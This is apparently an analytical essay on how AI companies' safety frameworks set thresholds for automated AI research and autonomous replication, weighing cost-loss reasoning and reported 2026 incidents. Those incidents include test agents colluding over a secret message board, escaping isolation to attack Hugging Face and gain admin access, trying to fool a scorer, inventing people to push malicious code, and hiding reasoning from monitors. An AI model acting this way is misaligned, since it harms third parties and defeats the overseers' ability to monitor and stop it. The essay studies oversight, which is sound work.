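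METR doesn't claim to be an independent overseer either, and it warned that the public should not treat its evaluation of Sol as robust formal oversight. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review, and OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on private information. Both times, METR published without having to change its conclusions. It takes no payment for this work, but it depends on the companies for access to their models.

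Anthropic has since given a little of this control to others. From April 2026, its policy let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside experts work within the company as embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

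Embedded evaluators could fix several of the problems above by writing the survey questions, talking to all the respondents, and seeing how computing power and staff time change from month to month. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* makes a proposal of this kind, with guidance on estimating how much automation is accelerating capabilities inside a company. METR also lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October 2026, but it began before the September promises, so it doesn't show that the companies have kept them.

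Access would let someone outside Anthropic examine the forecast behind the November announcement, though it would not settle what the normal pace is or how much weight a forecast deserves. An evaluator could record such a forecast before the models exist and later compare it with what happened.

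## Are these abilities too loosely tied to any concrete harm?

Even if outside experts could prove that a model had crossed an AI research threshold, a critic could still ask why that should worry anyone. Companies build models that debug code and run experiments because this work is useful, and most of those models will never contribute to a catastrophe. The threshold doesn't specify who could be harmed or how. If the worry is that a novice might use a model to make a pathogen, the company can train the model to refuse the relevant questions and hire experts to try to get around the refusals. For automated research, nobody can say which safeguards would be enough, because nobody has specified what they have to prevent. A company whose model crosses the threshold can take general precautions that may not help, or it can stop work that might have been harmless.

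### Meta's attempt to start from the harm

Meta built its first safety framework around this objection. Meta (2025) started with a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. It then worked back to the scenarios that could produce them and the abilities each scenario would need. It argued that this "outcomes-led" approach would help it "avoid over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". It also did not want to spread its efforts across theoretical risks that its own technology might never pose. The framework therefore covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

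Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios in its framework, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this condition would allow two companies with equally dangerous models to each argue that theirs was not unique. Even if a model did enable a scenario, Meta would first look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it could add them to the framework as new scenarios and move the model to a lower level.

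When judging how dangerous a model might become, Meta considered that automated AI research could make the model easier to improve. It treated research ability as something that could make the listed harms more likely, but gave it no threshold of its own.

In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control as a third area. METR's comparison, in which Meta covered only weapons and cyberattacks, is out of date on this point. Meta still calls its approach outcomes-led, but the outcomes in the new area are failures of evaluation before deployment and monitoring in use, rather than deaths or financial losses. A developer needs both evaluation and monitoring to stay in control. In one scenario, AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them. Meta links this scenario to one ability,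 autonomous AI research.

In 2025, Meta objected to judging risk by an ability alone, but it has since partly retreated from that position. It found that many routes to a loss of control pass through the same few failures, while many of the eventual harms "may not be reasonably foreseeable". It now has a threshold that assumes catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI system stopped performing as intended.

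Still, Meta's scenario is easier to act on than a general worry about fast progress, because it identifies what would go wrong first. If testing falls behind, the company can hold back new models until the tests catch up. But Meta hasn't said how good its testing has to be. Its example pass mark for biological weapons uses BioTIER, a test covering information that could help someone develop such weapons. A model has to refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent when testers use typical methods of getting around refusals. Meta's example marks for loss of control concern deception and misaligned behaviour, so an honest model could pass them and still speed up research beyond what Meta can evaluate.

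Meta gives an unusually concrete definition of faster progress. It would consider progress to be substantially accelerating if, in each of several fields such as mathematics and scientific knowledge, models reached the top of at least two recent benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' release. Outsiders could check this from public results. However, the outcome depends on how hard the benchmarks are, and it doesn't show whether automated research caused the speed-up.

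This version has no threshold for replication or acquiring resources, which Meta lists as emerging concerns because it considers the available tests too immature. Meta released its Muse Wonder models in October 2026 and cited a framework with a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). The risks it assessed still included loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), and Meta rated the risk remaining after safeguards as moderate or lower.

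### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's 2025 criteria, but it set a threshold for AI self-improvement and Meta at that time did not. OpenAI sets thresholds only in its Tracked Categories, and a risk must meet five criteria to qualify. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The table applies the criteria to self-improvement and to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), for which OpenAI set no threshold.

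| Criterion | AI self-improvement | ARA |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: someone can identify a causal path to severe harm | Partly. The path runs through other dangerous abilities | Partly. OpenAI's definition excludes the likeliest paths |
| Measurable: tests closely track the potential for the harm | Doubtful. Tests track research skill | Doubtful. Realistic tests of survival are slow and risky |
| Severe: the harm would reach OpenAI's definition | Only after further steps | Only with a very large number of copies |
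| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021 | Yes | Mostly. Computer worms could already copy themselves |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: felt at once, or impossible to put right | Unclear. A company can switch off its own models | Stronger, if nobody can remove every copy |

Measurability is a weak point in OpenAI's case for tracking self-improvement, because the company itself calls the resulting acceleration "hard-to-track". Yet *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes all of OpenAI's Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations". The measurability criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, but OpenAI's tests of debugging and other engineering work show only how useful a model is to researchers.

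ARA has almost the opposite problem. OpenAI's definition includes the harm, since a model must be able to survive, gather resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, all without using abilities from any Tracked Category. A rogue model that hacked banks to pay for its computers would therefore fall under cybersecurity, and one that helped make a pathogen would fall under biology. This leaves mainly lower-skilled crime on an enormous scale. If each copy stole $100 a day, about 5.5 million copies would have to operate for a year to cause $200 billion in losses.

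It is inconsistent for OpenAI to count the harms that self-improvement would cause through other abilities but not the harms that autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) would cause in the same way. Faster research kills nobody by itself, and the obvious ways it could lead to mass deaths are through better pathogens and better cyberattacks, both of which OpenAI already tracks. A model that escaped human control would also need some means of causing harm. If OpenAI excluded harms that depend on other abilities, little would be left in the self-improvement category.

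The last criterion favours ARA as well. If a company notices in time that its research is moving too fast, it can stop running the models, but it may not be able to stop copies on other people's computers. I think that if the five criteria were applied evenly, either both abilities would get a threshold or neither would.

There is a reasonable case for treating these abilities differently. OpenAI is deliberately automating its own research, so this ability is likely to matter sooner, and the company can respond on its own computers. But these reasons fall outside the criteria, and neither makes the path to harm any clearer.

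OpenAI's main difficulty is that its framework has no place for an ability that causes no direct harm but still deserves a threshold. Its Research Categories, which have no thresholds, include abilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine the safeguards against other risks. This describes self-improvement fairly well, since the danger OpenAI associates with its Critical level is that oversight can't keep up. OpenAI could add a separate test for such abilities, based on how much they raise the chance of harm in another category. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

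### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 starts from the amount of harm. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of that law and of the EU's code of practice. The framework describes the law's test as covering foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

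This is a much lower bar than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach. More paths from an early ability to a harm would count, and the words "materially contribute" also cover a model that is only one cause among several. But some bootstrapping steps don't fit the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. If millions of copies of a model each stole 100 dollars a day, the total damage could be enormous, but no theft would come near the limit unless a court treated them all as one incident.

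The EU's code of practice treats loss of control as a risk in its own right. OpenAI describes this risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which can happen without anyone getting hurt. OpenAI also includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, so its category covers both a dangerous situation and actual harms.

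OpenAI then divides loss of control into three tiers, which describe what a model can do:

| Tier | Ability to do work | Ability to escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but below the level of human experts | Deceives only in narrow situations when strongly prompted |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
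| 3 | Beats the best experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 3 is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while others are trying to stop it. This ability is very close to ARA, for which the Preparedness Framework has no threshold. OpenAI therefore includes the ability in its regulatory document, though it calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

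Combining two abilities in one tier can also leave some models unclassified. A model might do research as well as an expert but be poor at hiding, and it would then fit neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2. Yet the two abilities are dangerous for different reasons. Research skill could speed up progress without any deception, and a skilled deceiver could cause harm without being much of a researcher.

Even with these two legal definitions, someone has to estimate how much an ability raises the chance of 50 deaths, or of people losing control of an AI system, to judge whether an early threshold is justified.

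### How loose is too loose?

We can define "loosely tied" precisely. Suppose that the chance of severe harm over some period is 2 per cent, and that a model crosses an early threshold in 90 per cent of the cases that end in harm and 30 per cent of those that don't. These figures are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Imagine 1,000 such periods. Harm occurs in 20 of them, and the threshold fires in 18 of those. It also fires in 294 of the 980 harmless periods. Harm therefore occurs in 18 of the 312 periods in which the threshold fires, or 5.8 per cent. If the threshold doesn't fire, the chance of harm falls to about 0.3 per cent.

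In this example, 94 per cent of crossings are false alarms, so the critic is right that usually nothing terrible follows. But a crossing still nearly triples the estimated risk, because the threshold is crossed three times as often in harmful cases as in harmless ones. If it were crossed equally often in both, a crossing would not change the estimated risk.

The ratio can shrink as an ability spreads. Suppose ordinary commercial models become good enough to cross the threshold in 60 per cent of harmless periods. The chance of harm after a crossing then falls from 5.8 to about 3 per cent. A threshold that a company keeps for years may become too loosely tied to harm to be useful.

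To decide what to do after a crossing, a company can use the cost-loss rule, familiar from weather forecasting. If p is the probability of the harm, C the cost of a protective measure and L the loss it would avoid, the measure is worthwhile when

p > C / L

At a probability of 5.8 per cent, a measure is justified if it costs 1 per cent of the loss it would avoid, but not if it costs 20 per cent. For a loss of 200 billion dollars, the lower end of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, these measures would cost 2 billion and 40 billion dollars. The company should spend at most about 11.5 billion.

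The 2 billion dollar measure was already worthwhile at the original 2 per cent risk, so the company didn't need a threshold to justify it. The threshold is useful because it lets the company save the money when the risk is low, which helps the case for early thresholds. The table shows the average cost per period, including the expected loss from any harm that still occurs.

| Policy | Measure costs $2 billion | Measure costs $40 billion |
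|---|---|---|
| Never take the measure | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Always take it | $2.0 billion | $40 billion |
| Take it only when the threshold fires | $1.0 billion | $12.9 billion |

Taking the cheaper measure only when the threshold is crossed costs half as much as always taking it, even if the threshold is wrong 94 per cent of the time. For the expensive measure, acting on the threshold costs more than three times as much as doing nothing. A loose tie to harm therefore limits what a company can use a threshold to justify, but it isn't a reason to have no threshold.

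The calculation assumes that the measure prevents the whole loss, and the critic's point about unknown safeguards is strongest here. The 2 billion dollar measure would have to prevent about 17 per cent of the expected loss to be worth its cost after a crossing. It would not be worth it if better security prevented only a tenth, for example because most of the danger came from the company's own use of the model. A company therefore needs some reason to think that a safeguard would prevent a reasonable share of the harm, though it doesn't need to show that the safeguard would be sufficient.

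The comparison also has to use a safeguard's cost in dollars, not its share of a company's budget. Constantin puts the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent in computing overhead, which is a large burden for a company but could easily be far less than 20 per cent of the losses from a catastrophe. However, the company pays the whole cost of a safeguard, while the public would bear most of the loss. If a company counted only a tenth of the loss as its own, it would reject the 2 billion dollar measure even after the threshold was crossed.

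### What a list of harms leaves out

Defenders of early thresholds reply that a company can set a harm threshold only for harms it has thought of, while a threshold on automated research could also warn of dangers nobody predicted.

A list can also leave out harms that people have thought of. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and said many of the risks needed a response from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that society has to respond but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from dealing with the risk. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may not meet its criteria because they develop gradually or are partly reversible, and it handles those outside its framework.

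The critic can answer that a warning about unlisted harms gives a company very little to act on. OpenAI once had a category for "unknown unknowns" and removed it in 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes much else in the new version but welcomes this change, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. An AI research threshold is better than that category because it at least specifies an ability to test for. But after a model crosses the threshold, the company still has to find out which harm has become more likely.

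Meta holds regular workshops in which experts look for harms it has missed, and then designs tests for any they find. This keeps each threshold tied to a definite harm. It should work well while new abilities appear slowly enough for the experts to consider them. If automated research made abilities appear much faster, Meta's list of harms would fall behind when the company most needed it.

Another reply is that one ability can contribute to many harms. Suppose there are ten separate harms, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of occurring and a loss of 200 billion dollars. If a bootstrapping step raises each chance to 0.58 per cent, a safeguard against any one of them is worth at most about 1.2 billion dollars. A safeguard costing 2 billion dollars would not be justified for any single harm, but it would be if it protected against all ten, because it would then be worth up to 11.5 billion.

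This reply only works if the same safeguard helps against most of the ten harms, as security for a model's weights does when the danger comes from theft. A filter for questions about pathogens helps with only one or two. The critic can also object that the same reasoning would justify a threshold on the ability to read scientific papers, which contributes to many harms too, and nobody wants that threshold. The defender has to show that automated research raises the risk much more than ordinary improvements do, and nobody has measured this.

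### Pairing an early ability with a second one

A company can tie a threshold more closely to harm by requiring two abilities at once. OpenAI does this with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a serious threat, such as a cyberattack, through a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI sets no threshold for this ability alone, but if a model has it and also reaches High or Critical in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement, OpenAI may require a report on the safeguards against a misaligned model.

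The pairing makes sense because, to cause severe harm by itself, a model needs both the skill to do harm and the ability to act without help. Many harmless models will have only one of the two. The next table extends the earlier example, again with invented rates and a 2 per cent starting chance of harm.

| Threshold | Fires in harmful cases | Fires in harmless cases | Chance of harm after it fires |
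|---|---|---|---|
| Early ability alone | 90% | 30% | 5.8% |
| Early ability and a High capability elsewhere | 70% | 5% | 22% |
| Harm threshold alone | 60% | 2% | 38% |

At a 22 per cent chance of harm, the measure that costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent is just worth taking. But the company then misses 30 per cent of the harmful cases instead of 10 per cent. A threshold set on the final harm gives the strongest evidence of danger but misses the most cases, because the list of harms is incomplete.

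Joint thresholds also give less warning. If a model becomes autonomous 12 months before it could cause a harm but reaches High in biology only 2 months before, the joint threshold gives 2 months of warning, while the early threshold alone would give 12. A company can use both thresholds and reserve the more expensive safeguards for the joint one, but it then has less time to build the safeguards that take longest.

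OpenAI's version also has practical weaknesses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the report on misalignment is only a "potential" response, and that it isn't clear whether or when OpenAI will measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI's promise to publish test results covers Tracked Categories, which don't include autonomy, so outsiders might be unable to tell that a model had met both conditions. The same commentary tentatively suggests that High self-improvement should trigger safeguards against misalignment during internal use. This rule would be simpler, since a model that does much of a company's research is already working where a misaligned model could do the most damage.

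The two conditions can also overlap. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra, given suitable tools, can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to use them without anyone directing each step. A model that can do this already has considerable autonomy, so the second condition adds little for Critical cyber ability. It would add more in biology, where a model can reach High just by giving good advice to a novice.

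## Did the incidents of 2026 follow the order these thresholds assume?

An early threshold can warn of a harm only if a model crosses it before the harm occurs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. We can check which thresholds the developers had declared crossed before these incidents.

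### Three incidents

On 8 July OpenAI began a set of tests in which agents had to exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of the platform's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By 19 July agents also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

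The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to fool the scorer instead of solving them. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get past.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Redwood Research, a non-profit that took part in METR's investigation, attributes roughly 5 per cent of it to GPT-5.6 Sol.

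The breach led Anthropic to search 141,006 past runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

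AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 invented several people to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

| Dates in 2026 | Incident | Abilities involved | Harm | Thresholds declared by then |
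|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April, found on 24 July | Claude models broke into three organisations | Basic hacking, long unsupervised work | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of production data, malicious code run on 15 real systems | Anthropic's report on the incidents names none. It had placed its released models below its AI research threshold |
| 8–19 July | OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems | Finding and combining unknown flaws, coordination | Code run on dozens of servers, stolen credentials, some private data taken | Sol: High in cybersecurity and biology, below High in self-improvement. Research model: OpenAI's account gives no rating |
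| 25–28 July | 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol | Deception, programming, persistence | AISI has found none | The same as above for each model |

None of the developers had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) at the time, so none could have declared one crossed.

### Which warning came first?

The next table sets out the signs around the Hugging Face breach, for which OpenAI has published the most detailed timeline.

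| Event | Date | Time from the start of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deploys its first model rated High in cybersecurity | February | About 5 months before |
| An agent in training leaves a message for other agents | 12 May | 60 days before |
| An agent in training reaches the internet without permission | 26 May | 46 days before |
| OpenAI publishes its ratings for Sol | 9 July | 2 days before |
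| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | – |
| An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation | 19 July | 8 days after |
| OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | 7 August | 27 days after |
| OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical | 1 September | 52 days after |

The cybersecurity threshold gave the earliest warning, at its High level, but the warning did little good because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI ran the July tests with reduced safeguards and without its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

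The AI research thresholds gave no warning of the breach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol below High in self-improvement two days before the breach, and OpenAI gave a new version of Sol the same rating in August. Anthropic did not declare its AI research threshold met until November, four months after the breach.

A model might have crossed an ARA threshold before any of these. Claude Opus 4.5, which would probably have met Anthropic's 2023 version, came out in November 2025, about five months before the first of the Claude break-ins. But the safeguards that threshold required were already in place, and the models in the tests that went wrong ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for customers. Crossing the threshold would probably not have prevented the break-ins unless Anthropic had also changed how it ran its tests.

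The most useful warning was the agents' behaviour in training. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. When heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, the response leads did not know how significant the messages were. They blocked one route and rebuilt the affected service. The rebuild happened to delete the message board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. No capability threshold was involved. The company needed a rule for what to do when an agent left its permitted environment, and somebody with the authority to stop the run.

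### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

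The evidence became stronger over the following weeks. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on that test too, and used two previously unknown flaws while doing it. In assessments led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, two days before it began releasing the model.

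Astra took no part in the Hugging Face breach, so these dates don't show that OpenAI rated Astra too late. It is less clear whether the unreleased research model had already reached Critical in July. Without anyone directing them, its agents attacked production systems through previously unknown flaws, which sounds a lot like the second condition. But Hugging Face may not count as a well-defended target in OpenAI's sense, and hundreds of agents pooled their work, reaching milestones that METR found none could have reached alone.

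This is a problem for any threshold that a company tests one agent at a time. Before the breach, OpenAI reported that Sol had found bugs and building blocks for attacks in two browsers but had not produced a complete attack by itself under the conditions tested. It warned that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. Such thresholds can also miss what agents do by combining their efforts. If the research model had in effect reached Critical, the level that would have required safeguards during development, OpenAI's harm threshold gave no timely warning of it.

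### Were these the wrong abilities to test?

On one reading, the incidents are evidence against setting thresholds on bootstrapping steps. The harm came from hacking skill and poor containment, and no model involved had met an AI research threshold. OpenAI's Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity while still below High in self-improvement, which is the reverse of the order the thresholds assume.

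The order depends partly on where OpenAI set the levels. If the requirement for High self-improvement had been low enough, models would have reached that threshold first. AI tools may also have helped build the models that did the hacking. If so, research ability contributed before the harm, but at a level below the one OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI has not published anything showing how large this contribution was.

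AI research thresholds are meant to warn that abilities are outrunning a company's oversight, not to predict break-ins. Yet oversight fell behind at both OpenAI and AISI without anyone declaring that research had sped up. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Companies may therefore lose track of their models at a lower level of capability than they expect.

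The first reading isn't enough to justify harm thresholds, however. Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic openings rather than complex flaws. Those break-ins didn't require advanced hacking, so a threshold on that ability might not have caught the models responsible. In each incident, an agent with internet access worked for a long time on a difficult task. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and those 198 included 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Good containment and a way for agents to give up would have helped, whatever the models' ratings.

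### Were the incidents themselves the early sign?

The other reading is based on severity. The three accounts mention no injuries, and the losses they describe appear far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If the thresholds are meant for catastrophes, no threshold has come too late yet, and the break-ins are themselves a warning. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". One of the people who investigated it agrees in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and adds that it might be the last warning shot we get.

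Agents also did some of what the ARA threshold was meant to catch. They were very good at noticing when a plan had failed and trying another. They took control of other people's servers, and some at OpenAI stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials for the group. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed at all of them, but it opened the accounts it needed by another route. The agents of 2023 had often failed to open accounts.

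The record includes no known case of self-copying. Anthropic found no case of a model copying itself out of its test environment, and OpenAI's summary of the breach describes none. The agents kept running on computers that OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI paid for and could switch off, and AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. The agents never had to show that they could carry on while people tried to stop them. Their new message board is the closest example, but OpenAI had removed the old one by accident, not to stop them from communicating.

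A more serious difficulty is that an ARA threshold measures what a model can do, while the surprise in 2026 was largely about what models would do unprompted. METR's 2023 tests deliberately did not measure inclination, which need not rise with capability. OpenAI later gave models the hardest tasks from the July test in a simulated environment, with tempting targets nearby. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get at those targets in 56 per cent of runs. Astra never did, although it is much better at hacking. Anthropic saw a weaker form of this pattern, in which Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that a target was real, while a newer research model stopped.

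Astra's result is encouraging but limited. OpenAI has cautioned that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. It also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does, which makes monitoring harder. Still, if a more capable model can be less likely to attack, a threshold on ability alone will be a poor guide to when such incidents occur, though it can indicate how bad they could become. The second reading is therefore a better argument for tracking unsanctioned behaviour alongside ability than for the old ARA threshold.

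### What so few cases can settle

The incidents show that models their developers placed below the AI research threshold can harm real organisations, so a company can't treat that rating as a sign that an agent is safe to run without containment.

The three incidents don't establish that hacking is the usual route to harm, because all of them happened in cybersecurity tests in which people had asked the agents to break into something. Anthropic then searched only its cybersecurity tests. If companies had told thousands of agents to make money, with as little supervision, the first incidents might have involved fraud and looked much more like failures of an ARA threshold.

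The sample is also very small. Even if an AI research threshold came before half of all harms of this kind, it would miss three independent cases in a row one time in eight. These three cases are not independent, since Sol and Mythos 5 each appear in two of them.

The rates differ widely between settings. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, and Sol in 1 of 35. Anthropic found break-ins in about 1 of every 23,500 runs it reviewed. AISI and Anthropic counted different things, but much of the gap probably comes from how they set up the tests. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Nobody can use the July figures to estimate how often models would take such actions with ordinary customers.

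It is also uncertain what the agents believed. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 reasoned that its action would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. This matters because an attack on a real company by mistake shows a need for better test environments, while an agent that knows the company is real and continues, as Opus 4.7 did in four runs, is closer to the danger behind the ARA threshold.

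The first reading would be much stronger if a severe attack occurred while every developer's models were still below the AI research and ARA levels. The strongest evidence for the second would be an agent that had its normal safeguards, knew that its targets were real, and kept itself running after its operators tried to shut it down.

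## What should crossing an early threshold require?

When a threshold is set on a final harm, developers can infer the safeguard from that harm, such as refusals and filters for questions about pathogens. Anthropic credits its policy with prompting it to build such filters and keep improving their accuracy.

Crossing a bootstrapping threshold doesn't point to a specific safeguard. Companies want models that do AI research, so training a model to refuse research requests would defeat the purpose. Their frameworks call for responses ranging from further study to a halt in development, and some of these have little to do with the reason for the threshold.

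### Study and closer watching

OpenAI has the mildest response. For abilities in its Research Categories, such as autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), it promises to work on threat models and better tests, but it doesn't have to add any safeguards. This takes little effort and suits an ability whose path to harm is unclear. But OpenAI has set no deadline for deciding whether an ability should have a threshold, so a model could become dangerous through that ability while OpenAI is still studying it.

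In April 2026 Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its Critical Capability Levels and cover significant risks that may appear before a model can pose severe ones. Google scales down its response to match the lower risk. One level covers weapons. The other, Stealth and Situational Awareness, is the lowest level on Google's scale for misalignment and AI research. A model reaches it when it understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough to put human control in doubt.

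Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the risk of misalignment, based on the model's abilities, its inclinations and the company's defences. If a high-risk use inside the company looks too dangerous, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous inclinations.

Considering inclination makes sense because a more capable model can be less likely to attack, as OpenAI found with Astra. But Google would have to judge a model's inclinations mostly from its behavior, and a model at this level may know when it is being tested and be able to hide what it does. The exception is therefore weakest for the models this level is meant to catch. Google would need evidence that a stealthy model couldn't easily fake, for example from inspecting its internal activity.

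### Security for the weights

When a model crosses an AI research threshold, the usual response is to protect its weights better. Google recommends stronger security for these thresholds than for any of its misuse thresholds. It uses a security scale from the research institute RAND, and recommends a level it calls 2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can replace research teams.

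Google recommends its tightest security for a model that could do all of the company's AI research, even though that threshold names no victim, and its reasons are good. The people who would gain most from a model's help with a biological weapon probably don't have the skill to steal the model. Defenders can adapt to a stolen hacking model. But someone with enough computers who stole a model that could do all of Google's AI research might soon build models far beyond every other threshold. Google recommends less security for a model that only accelerates research because it expects the acceleration to come from models combined with the company's own systems, which someone who stole the weights wouldn't get.

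Security is also a reasonable response to ARA, because it makes it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company. OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise a different danger, that a company's research advances faster than its oversight. Security does much less to address this, because a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose track of what its models can do.

### A written case that the model is safe

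Anthropic's 2025 policy included a requirement that addressed that danger more directly. If a model could do an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic had to strengthen security and also produce an affirmative case, a written argument that identifies the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. The company had to show that a misaligned model couldn't do much damage from where it was deployed, for instance because other systems checked its code before anyone used it, but it didn't have to predict who would be hurt.

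When Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that a model had crossed that threshold, it began writing sabotage risk reports, which examine whether a model could undermine the company from inside. This was a sensible response to an unclear result, because a report takes mainly staff time and little is lost if the model turns out to be below the threshold. But a sabotage report doesn't address how much well-behaved models could speed up research.

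In February 2026 Anthropic broadened the idea into Risk Reports, which it promised to publish every three to six months. Each report covers the models' abilities, the threats, the safeguards, and any gap between what Anthropic does and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, makes a similar proposal for training. It argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration, because the new abilities that emerge at each level make such rigour difficult. Since the requirement would apply to every frontier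 run, nobody would first have to decide whether a model had crossed an AI research threshold.

Google asks for a safety case at its Critical levels before outside release or high-risk use within the company, but not before further development. Using a model for AI research would presumably count as high-risk use, so the rule would cover the activity that matters most.

### A halt

OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is the only one of these responses that directly limits the speed of progress, so it best addresses the worry about acceleration. It would also do far more harm than the others in the event of a false alarm.

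The halt's weakness is that nobody knows what should end it. For a model that is Critical in cybersecurity, a company can list the obvious measures, such as isolating the model from the internet and monitoring all its tool use. For self-improvement, the company would have to specify adequate oversight for research that moves faster than its staff can follow. If it can't, the halt either continues indefinitely or ends when the company decides that whatever oversight it has built is enough.

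The company also has to stop the right activity. Suppose it suspends training of its newest model but lets thousands of existing copies keep looking for better training methods. When the halt ends, it can apply all their findings at once, and the jump in ability may be larger than if training had never stopped.

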